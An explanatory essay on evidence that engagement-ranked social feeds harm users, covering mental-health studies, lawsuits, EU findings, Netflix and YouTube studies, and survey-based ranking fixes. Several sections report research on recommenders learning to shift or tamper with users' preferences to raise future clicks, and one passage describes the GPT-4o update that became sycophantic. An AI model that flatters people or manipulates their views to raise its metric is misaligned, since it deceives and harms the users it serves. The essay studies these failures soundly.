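The public argument is mostly about teenagers, although most of the experiments have studied adults. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the best-known of those who blame smartphones and social media for the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, has replied that troubled teenagers may use social media more, or differently, without it having caused their troubles. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded from a review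 of the research that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though the committee did not say that social media was harmless to every teenager.

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of evidence to trust. Haidt's side can point out that distress rose as social media spread, and that many surveys find heavy users to be less happy. But many other things changed over the same years, and unhappy people may turn to their phones. According to Allcott and his co-authors on the election study, one recent meta-analysis alone included 226 correlational studies. When they applied standard correlational methods to their own participants, the results differed from those of the experiment in both directions. This suggests that more correlational studies won't settle the matter, whichever side they favour.

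One result from the experiment supports the worry about young women. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, helped people over 35 more than younger people. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the result for young women is weak evidence until it is replicated.

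For comparison, a different measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. Deactivating Instagram improved the emotional state of people in that age group by about 17% of that amount. This figure is not an estimate of Instagram's share of the decline, because five weeks without the app provide little evidence about the effects of growing up with it, or about how friendships change once everyone has it. Haidt could argue that the true share is much larger for these reasons. A sceptic could reply that, for the same reasons, the share is unknown.

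Self-control is even harder to judge in adolescents. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems, so overuse may be more common among them. They found similar effects in participants under 30, but had no participants under 18. They also think younger users may get more out of social media, because they rely on it for entertainment and to keep up with friends. Adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, in which case someone else has to decide how much is too much.

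Recent studies of phone restrictions in schools give more direct evidence about teenagers. Allcott and colleagues describe a growing number that found improvements in pupils' well-being, academic performance, or both. But pupils also use phones to take photos, play games and send messages in class, so these results provide little evidence about ranked feeds in particular.

### Evidence that ranking is the cause

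Some of the best evidence that a social network can harm young people's mental health comes from before Facebook had a news feed. In 2004 and 2005, Facebook opened to students at some American colleges earlier than at others. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that were still waiting. If the share of students reporting depression had risen by 3 percentage points at the first group of colleges and by 1 at the second, for example, this method would attribute 2 points to Facebook. It assumes that without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

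Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health and led more students to say that poor mental health was affecting their studies. They think this happened because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The site these students used was little more than a directory of profiles. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had neither a feed of content nor general photo sharing, so engagement ranking cannot have caused this harm.

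The ranking on today's platforms could still do harm by making social comparison worse, as Lerman proposed in her account of eating disorders. But the study means that critics cannot treat evidence of harm from social media as evidence against ranking, because some of the harm may come from people seeing one another's lives on display.

There is better evidence that ranking makes people spend more time on platforms. For example, Guess and colleagues found that people used platforms less when given a chronological feed. But people can spend more time on a platform without using it compulsively. Allcott and colleagues distinguish merely engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in the future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict it. Both increase time spent. The table illustrates the difference with invented figures, in minutes a day.

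| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed that is merely engaging | Ranked feed that is addictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Time the user would choose in advance | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Overuse | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The platform would see use rise from 40 minutes to 60 in both ranked feeds, but the user would regret the extra 20 only in the addictive one. To find out which of the two real feeds resemble, researchers could combine two existing methods by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed, then offering everyone time limits and seeing who uses them. If people on the ranked feed tried to cut more minutes than people on the chronological one, ranking would be making self-control harder. So far, the large experiments that switched people between feeds have been about politics, and the one that measured self-control did not change the feeds. Allcott and colleagues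 ask for more research on the distinction between engaging and addictive features, partly because courts and legislators now need it.

Separating the effect of ranking from the effects of other features would take further work, because the features probably reinforce one another. Autoplay would be less tempting if the next video were usually dull, and a good ranker can add less if the page ends. Suppose ranking alone adds 10 minutes a day to a user's time, endless scrolling alone adds 5, and the two together add 30. Removing only ranking would then cut use by 25 minutes, and removing only endless scrolling would cut it by 20. These reductions add up to 45 minutes, more than the 30 that the two features added. There is then no single correct answer to how much of the overuse is due to ranking, although researchers could still measure what would happen if a platform removed it.

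New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to users under 18 unless a parent consents, may provide a useful test. Comparing teenagers in New York with teenagers elsewhere, before and after platforms comply, would come much closer to isolating the effect of ranking than deactivation studies do. The comparison would be most reliable if it included all teenagers in the state, whether or not their parents consent, because families who consent will differ from families who refuse.

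Even if ranking contributes little to compulsive use, optimizing for engagement might still cause it through other features. Allcott and colleagues note that companies often engineer features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and short videos to maximize engagement. If a company tests autoplay and keeps it because people then watch for longer, it has chosen autoplay to serve the same goal that guides its ranking.

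If simple features such as the endless page cause most of the overuse, that would support the argument that feeds are a specification failure more than the argument from strong optimization. A designer could think of an endless page in an afternoon, and a single test could show that it increases use. The lesson would be about what companies choose to reward, and there would be little reason to expect the problem to grow as their models become more powerful. If overuse instead depends on how well the ranker predicts each person's weaknesses, better models should make it worse.

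### Verdicts and preliminary findings

Courts and regulators have reached firmer conclusions than researchers, though about slightly different questions. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley, or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands of similar ones to reach trial.

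Kaley's lawyers focused mostly on design features other than ranking, especially infinite scroll and autoplay, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for what other people post. The companies still objected repeatedly that questions were straying into content. Ranking is harder to challenge in court than infinite scroll because it works by choosing among other people's posts. The case's focus on infinite scroll is therefore weak evidence that it is the most harmful feature.

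A "substantial factor" also need not be the only cause or even the main one. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence had contributed to one person's illness, on the evidence they heard over five weeks. They did not have to estimate how often this happens to other users, or decide whether Kaley would have been better off with an equally endless chronological feed. Meta's response that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" does not really answer the verdict, because an app can be one of several causes.

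In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Her decision added no scientific evidence. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported on July 15 that YouTube had done the same. The appeals may well be decided on Section 230 and the trial's procedure, so even a reversal might not help answer the question of causation.

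A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that its platforms harm children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal. State prosecutors brought the case, which concerned online safety as well as mental health, so the verdict is even less specific to ranking than the one in Los Angeles.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can break the act by ignoring a risk, even if nobody has measured how much harm resulted. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, made a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken it in this way. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană* lists the features the Commission considered addictive: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized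 recommender system. The Commission thought such features can constantly reward users with new content and so put them into an "autopilot mode" that weakens their self-control.

The Commission relied on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, the company's answers to its questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. It may therefore have seen evidence about ranking that outside researchers have not. But its preliminary finding covers the four features as a group, and it also suggested that TikTok combine several remedies by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender. If TikTok made all these changes at once and compulsive use fell, researchers could not tell which change had caused the drop.

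TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company can examine the Commission's files and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A legal researcher told Stokel-Walker that appeals in earlier cases had taken a year or more. In November the Commission made a separate preliminary finding about the recommender itself (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

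The Commission also objected that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could use the same figures to measure how much its ranking contributes to compulsive use. It would only have to give some users a less personalized feed, keep infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications the same, and check whether fewer teenagers watched late at night.

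## How strong is the optimizer, and does it change its users?

If strong optimization for engagement causes the damage, better rankers should cause more of it. So it matters how much modern rankers increase engagement over simple ones, and whether any of that increase comes from changing what people want.

### How much engagement better ranking adds

According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), counts of clicks on recommendations had credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of websites' activity and revenue, but probably overstated their effect. Someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but she might have searched for one anyway.

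*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates what Netflix users would watch if their recommendations were different. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix, and the sixth had been a paid contractor there. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from, and used it to simulate simpler recommenders. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches something on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles dominate.

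| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Matrix factorization predicts each user's tastes from patterns in what many users have watched. Netflix relied on it about ten years earlier, though the simulation used a basic, untuned version. On these figures, basic personalization accounts for half of the gap between random titles and the current system, and later progress accounts for a quarter.

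Netflix never gave users the simpler recommenders, so these results depend on the model. Zielnicki and colleagues tested it against a five-week experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent for groups of about a million users. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched. The researchers think the losses in the table are probably underestimates, because users would come to trust a worse recommender less.

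Ranking may matter more on social media. Netflix users can search for a title or continue a series, and the simulation did not change the "continue watching" row, whereas ranking determines nearly everything that users of a video feed see. In October 2025, Zuckerberg reported gains of 5% in time spent on Facebook and 10% on Threads, each at least as large as Netflix's gain from a decade of progress. If a feed gained 5% every year for ten years, time spent would rise by 63%. But Zuckerberg was talking to investors, and a company's account of its own success is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

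A ranker can also increase engagement a lot and still be far from the maximum engagement it could achieve. Facebook's experience with angry reactions suggests this, as does the extra time people spent on X under Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings.

### Predicting the next click or planning ahead

Most of the ranking described so far is myopic, meaning that the system scores a post by the predicted reactions to that post alone. Reinforcement learning can instead train a recommender to choose posts that maximize engagement over a longer period. The training then also rewards the effect of today's post on what the user does tomorrow.

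Suppose a recommender shows a man two posts in a row. He has a 50% chance of clicking on local news and a 40% chance of clicking on a conspiracy theory. Seeing a conspiracy theory makes him more interested in the subject, so his chance of clicking on a second one is 80%. His interest in news stays the same.

| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| News | News | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
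| News | Conspiracy theory | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Conspiracy theory | News | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Conspiracy theory | Conspiracy theory | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A myopic ranker shows news first, because news has 0.5 expected clicks and the conspiracy theory has 0.4, and then shows news again. A recommender trained on total clicks shows the conspiracy theory first, which loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first post but gains 0.3 on the second. If a later click counts for a fraction γ of a present one, the recommender will do this whenever 0.3γ is more than 0.1, or γ is more than a third.

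A recommender can benefit in the same way from making someone predictable. If a woman's choices depend on her mood, many recommendations won't suit her, and a system that plans ahead could gain by getting her into the habit of choosing the same thing every time.

A myopic ranker can still change people. If the man's initial chance of clicking on a conspiracy theory were 55%, the myopic ranker would show him one and his interest would grow just as much. The ranker would not count that growth when choosing the first post, so it would not favor posts that have this effect. The calculation is the same for good and bad changes, so if the posts had been about chess instead, the same policy would have increased the man's interest in chess.

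Planning ahead is also much harder in a real feed than in this example. The system would have to infer from its records that one post changed what a user clicked on weeks later, after thousands of other posts.

### Simulated users

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning algorithm will start to do the second. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm does not act on it.

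In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each zero on average. Predicting zero for both minimizes its present error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the next round easier. Ordinary learners trained only to reduce their present error did not do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to accept larger present errors to make later rounds easier, even though each was still training on its present error alone.

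A/B testing also keeps whichever version does best, so it could select a ranker that makes people easier to please even if every version only predicts the next click. Nobody knows whether ordinary A/B tests are long and precise enough to do this.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender whose users always become more interested in the kind of article it shows them. The users' interests changed under every algorithm, but faster and further with population-based training. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused the larger shift only when accuracy was above about 60%. This roughly fits the argument from strong optimization, in which side effects appear once the optimizer is good enough to find them. The researchers also tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the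 changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) compares myopic and long-term recommenders on simulated users. These users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and users with particular preferences choose more consistently, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the engagement they got, by the preferences users had at the start, and by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

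| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender. It did so by moving users to a narrow range of preferences, and their eventual choices had no value by their original standards. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized version predictably did well on the last two measures, since the researchers had trained it on them. Starting preferences are also a questionable standard, because people often come to like things for good reasons.

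Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to get more engagement later. Their theoretical result is that if recommendations affect opinions, and opinions affect later clicks, then training a system on long-run clicks may reward it for changing opinions. The system could therefore learn to tamper, but the result doesn't show that it will.

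They tested this by simulating a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Based on research about political backlash, they assumed that articles from the other side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards. With a left-wing user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning the user's views. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan, and then it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did neither with centrists.

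This strategy earned about as much reward as a crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the recommender kept learning to tamper although a harmless policy would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that a company able to detect tampering could forbid it without losing much engagement.

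In all three papers, the researchers specified how recommendations would affect people in their simulations. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The simulations make it credible that an algorithm could learn Russell's mechanism, but they don't estimate how much it has affected real users.

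### Looking for drift on YouTube

Field studies have mostly examined the simpler question of whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers toward extreme or partisan videos. *Systematic review*, a survey of this research, found that most studies did not consider personalization. Many started from a chosen video and followed recommendations at random. This method can show which videos YouTube links together, but not what it would recommend to a particular person or which recommendations that person would choose.

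*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a better method. Four bots first watch the same videos that a real person watched, so YouTube has no basis for treating them differently. One bot then continues with the person's actual history, while the other three each follow a fixed rule, watching either the top recommendation, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage. If the person's own history is more partisan than what the rule-following bots see, the recommender cannot be the only cause of that partisanship.

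On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the difference was greatest for users who watched the most partisan material. A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting their old habits after about 30 videos, though the homepage changed more slowly.

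*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots with new accounts, divided equally among six political groups. The recommendations drew the bots away from both political extremes, and more strongly from the far right than from the far left. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what real people watched. A small group who already held resentful views about race and gender did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

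These results fit Munger and Phillips' view that demand explains most far-right viewing, and are evidence against a steady pull toward extremes. But the studies tested YouTube after it began demoting far-right creators in 2019, so they provide little evidence about earlier versions of the recommender. They are also a weak test of preference shift, because a bot has no tastes to change. It can only show what YouTube recommends to someone who behaves in a fixed way. If months of recommendations had changed the real users' tastes, the histories that the bots copied would already include those changes, which would look like the users' own choices.

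### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed. It asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in an average user's daily feed.

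Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second received a reminder. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. As expected, the bonus had no effect on people who never opened the app during those hours.

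Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on their interest. In their view, the campaign's reminders supplied that data, and the system adjusted these users' feeds. For the next eight weeks, the feeds of users in the campaign did contain a slightly different mix of videos. The categories that gained were mostly ones that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see.

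Random assignment makes the rise in use fairly convincing, but this explanation is less secure. Among people who received a reminder only because of the bonus, the figures imply that late-night use rose by about 93%, a remarkable effect for one clip of less than 30 seconds. In the weeks after the campaign, games' share of the feed also grew by 3.9% relative to its previous level, compared with 0.6% for celebrity entertainment, perhaps simply because people watch more gaming videos late at night. Habit could also explain some of the persistence, since Allcott and colleagues found that a temporary change in phone use continues to affect use for weeks. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would not change the mix of videos in this way. They also report that the recommender adjusted most for users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but those estimates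 are not statistically significant.

If this is right, the ranker was missing engagement that a tiny amount of experimentation could uncover. It could learn quickly from new data but could not find that engagement by itself. It also didn't need a long-term plan to turn a campaign against late-night scrolling into more late-night scrolling. Retraining on users' reactions was enough, because nothing in its objective penalized this kind of engagement.

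In this account, though, the recommender found tastes that people already had rather than creating new ones. The researchers describe the result as a better match between users and videos. They did not measure whether people were happier or more tired, so it is unclear whether the better match benefited anyone but the platform.

### Users who train their feeds

Users can try to influence a ranker too, for instance by scrolling quickly past videos they would enjoy but do not want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models the burden this places on them. It builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, but in this version the reflective self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and the impulsive self then determines how long the user stays. The platform maximizes engagement and learns from what the user accepts.

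Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works, and the platform can recommend either calm music or her favourite singer. When she accepts a recommendation, she listens to calm music for 10 minutes on average and to the singer for 30. If she always accepts calm music and accepts the singer with probability f, her expected listening time is 10 minutes for calm music and 30f minutes for the singer. The platform will therefore recommend calm music only if f is less than a third. To get calm music, she has to turn down her favourite singer more than two times out of three, and she loses some enjoyment each time.

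Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about future recommendations. For a simplified case with two kinds of content, the paper proves that users whose foresight exceeds a critical level can steer the algorithm toward what they want, while the rest do better to go along with what it offers. Other users make steering harder, because the platform's initial guess is based on everyone's behaviour, and a woman with unusual wishes has to show that hers differ.

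A more accurate ranker would not remove this burden, since the model already assumes that the platform responds to users as well as it can. Users need much less foresight if they can signal their preferences through a small effort that brings them no direct benefit, such as an extra click to show they are not interested. X's "not interested" button works roughly this way. The result is purely theoretical, although the paper cites experiments in which people changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations.

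### Has more optimization widened the gap between engagement and value?

The best evidence on this would come from comparing stronger and weaker rankers that pursue the same objective. The Netflix study makes this comparison for engagement, and one of its results goes against the argument from strong optimization. The current recommender gets more engagement than matrix factorization, yet it spreads viewing over many more titles. An optimizer that sacrificed everything outside its metric might have been expected to concentrate viewing on fewer titles. But variety may not have been outside the metric, because Netflix has reason to think it keeps subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues also decline to estimate how much users benefit.

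Giving more weight to users' approval seems to have made at least one chat assistant worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in A/B tests, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* points out that methods that train language models on human approval assume that approval reflects what people really want. The failure in GPT-4o was obvious enough for users to complain at once, but a feed that became slightly less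 worthwhile every month might never provoke the same reaction.

For feeds, a company could randomly assign users to a popularity list, a basic personalized ranker or its best current model. All three would need the same pool of posts and the same definition of engagement. The company would then ask users in each group whether their time had been worth it. The table gives invented results, with the popularity list set at 100.

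| | Popularity list | Basic ranker | Best ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 100 | 110 | 115 |
| Surveyed value, if better ranking keeps helping users | 100 | 110 | 115 |
| Surveyed value, if it stops helping them | 100 | 108 | 108 |
| Surveyed value, if it starts to harm them | 100 | 106 | 95 |

The gap widens in both of the last two rows, but people are worse off with the best ranker than with the popularity list only in the last row. Comparing a platform's surveys from 2016 and 2026 would not be an adequate substitute, because companies changed their objectives, formats and much else over those years.

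The same experiment could test for preference shift. After six months, the company would move everyone to one ranker and record what they chose and what they said they wanted. If people who had used the best ranker still preferred different things from people who had used the popularity list, the rankers would have changed them. Researchers would also have to reset the lists of followed accounts, because Gauthier and colleagues found that these lists can preserve an algorithm's influence.

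## Can the objective be repaired by asking users what they value?

YouTube has changed what its recommender optimizes at least twice, each time after noticing that the old measure rewarded videos people did not really want. Facebook has tried several survey questions for similar reasons. If these changes worked, ordinary engineering may be able to fix a bad objective.

### YouTube's changes of objective

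YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted clicks, even when the videos were deceptive. YouTube's 2021 history of the system, written by an employee who had worked on it for over a decade, gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps finding videos of people talking about it.

In March 2012, YouTube began to favour suggested videos that people kept watching, and it later did the same in search. It told creators that it was counting what people watched after the suggested video as well as the suggested video itself. Some creators had already responded by shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others by lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that these changes might not work.

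Accounts of the results conflict. YouTube reported in 2012 that total viewing time rose immediately, and in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. But Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had also fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That is a rise of 17%, so if views fell by 20%, total viewing would have dropped by about 7%, although the figures may cover different periods. Viewing grew greatly in the longer run. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, YouTube claimed growth of 50% a year after the change, but online video was growing quickly anyway.

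In 2012 YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. By 2021 it had qualified this, in a history whose author admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Someone who spends 30 minutes on a three-star video and 10 minutes on a five-star one has 40 minutes of watch time but only 10 of valued watch time. A model predicts the ratings other viewers would have given, and YouTube leaves some real ratings out of the model's training to check its predictions.

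### Turning a few answers into a ranking

Facebook's staff had reasons to distrust engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 post in which Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with material close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Facebook started asking users whether posts were "worth your time" and predicting their answers. When it added these predictions to the ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it added buttons that let users ask for more or less of a kind of post, and Meta (2022) noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask for less of the same.

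Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. The company thought that likes and watch time favoured videos with short-term appeal over ones that matched people's real interests. The system works as follows:

1. The app picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
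2. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who saw the survey and who replied.
3. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or a no, and train a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main ranker's existing predictions, such as how likely the user is to engage with the video.
4. The small model estimates the chance of a "yes" for any user and video, including users who have never answered a survey.
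5. The ranker uses this estimate as one more input to the video's score.

In the simplest version, the scoring formula gains one term:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ + kq

Here q is the predicted probability of a favourable answer and k is its weight. Suppose the system could show a user either a prank or a guide to mending a bicycle. The engagement terms add up to 0.30 for the prank and 0.24 for the guide, but q is 0.40 for the prank and 0.60 for the guide.

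| Weight k | Prank | Bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The guide overtakes the prank when k passes 0.3. Below that, the survey changes both scores but not what the user sees first.

The predictions are often poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers. If half of all answers are favourable and the predicted probabilities are accurate on average, most predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Even with a prediction of 0.6 for the bicycle guide, four in ten people who watched it would be disappointed. Such a model is not much help in judging a single video, but it can help in choosing among many. If its predictions follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of 100 videos would have about a 75% chance of a favourable answer.

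Meta has also tested a more cautious formula, which changes a video's score only if the model is fairly confident. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a version that adds a fixed bonus if q is above 0.76 and subtracts an amount proportional to 0.38 − q if q is below 0.38. The prank and the bicycle guide both fall between these limits, so the prank would stay on top however large the bonus. The researchers set the limits so that about 80% of the promoted videos would deserve promotion, but only about 60% of the demoted ones would deserve demotion.

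### Choosing the question

When Meta's previous rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, users agreed 48% of the time. The survey model raised this to 63% and increased the share of real matches found from 45% to 66%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The better ratings are weak evidence of a better feed, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to much the same question. The rise in engagement is independent of the survey, but it is surprisingly large for one change, and Meta does not explain exactly what it counted. The rise also suggests that, for this question at least, what users said did not conflict with what the company wanted, so Meta gave up nothing by adopting the repair.

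Bakhshi and colleagues looked for a question that would serve the company's interest in getting people to return. They asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other users whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time. A model using extensive data on users' behaviour could predict with 78% accuracy whether they would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

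This is consistent with Meta's claim that the Reels survey improved retention, the share of people who keep coming back. A user's answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether they return the next day, while better videos throughout the feed still bring more people back.

The question about returning is a strange way to learn what people value. Someone who watches videos every night and wishes she didn't could truthfully answer "very likely", predicting her behaviour without approving of it. Training a feed on her answer would reward compulsive use. The question seems to filter out some bad content. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%, while sessions per user rose by just 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such a short test cannot establish long-run value to users.

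### Who answers, and what they mean

Most people never see a given survey, many who see it will ignore it, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) therefore overrates questionnaire answers when it treats them as sparse but high in quality because they directly reflect users' true satisfaction.

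Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 casual users and 1,000 heavy users. Among casual users, 2% reply, and 40% of those are satisfied. Among heavy users, 10% reply, and 70% of those are satisfied. Of the 120 people who reply, 78 are satisfied, or 65%. If each group's replies are typical of that group, the true figure is 55%. The platform can recover it by counting each casual user's reply five times as much as a heavy user's. Bakhshi and colleagues make a more elaborate correction of this kind, using age, region, activity and time on the platform. But such weighting doesn't help if annoyed users of every type are more likely to dismiss the survey, and it can't recover the opinions of people who have already quit.

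Random surveys have an advantage over likes and reports, which come disproportionately from a small number of very active people. Surveys can also ask directly about bad experiences, providing negative feedback that is scarce in the logs. According to *USM* (2024), recommenders tend to give too much weight to positive reactions because negative ones are rare.

The answers depend heavily on wording. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had often found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They had also found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" does little to separate a decent post from an excellent one, since both qualify. YouTube once dealt with this by offering the choices "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely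 good" and "absolutely outstanding".

A company can also choose the wording to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff could try different questions until they find an innocuous one that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the staff may have had a good cause, but they used users' opinions to support a judgement they had already made.

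Creators would find it harder to manipulate a random survey than a count of likes, since they cannot choose who gets asked. But they can still manipulate the model's predictions of survey answers. If the model has learned that people approve of videos with certain features, such as a calm voice or a high rate of saves, creators can copy those features without making their videos more worthwhile. The company would then need new survey answers to notice that the pattern no longer held.

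### What people at the platforms have learned

Cunningham and colleagues drew on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, most of them connected with seven large platforms. The group discussed and revised 20 propositions that the organizers had drafted beforehand, and the authors then looked for public evidence. The table lists some of the main propositions.

| Proposition | Some of the public evidence |
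|---|---|
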